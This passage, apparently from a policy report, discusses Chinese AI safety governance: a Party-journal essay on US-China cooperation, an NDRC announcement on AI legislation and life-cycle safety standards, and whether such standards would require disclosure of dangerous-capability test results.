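In an essay in a Party journal, Qing Yuan blames the lack of cooperation on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and says the resulting mistrust has held back joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan recommends that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. If officials followed this advice, China and the United States would exchange information about floods and epidemics long before they discussed the results of dangerous-capability tests. The essay has no legal force,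 so it obliges nobody to report anything.

China may adopt binding rules on AI safety. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the NDRC said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could reach further than the present rules because they could apply during training, before a company offers anything to the public.

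The announcement itself creates no duty to disclose. Chinese law has both mandatory and recommended national standards, and companies can usually ignore the recommended ones unless a regulator or customer insists on them. A mandatory standard might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and keep records, but it could let them show those records only to officials. Its effect on a state-run project would depend on whether it covered models that the public never uses, which the 2023 rules leave out.
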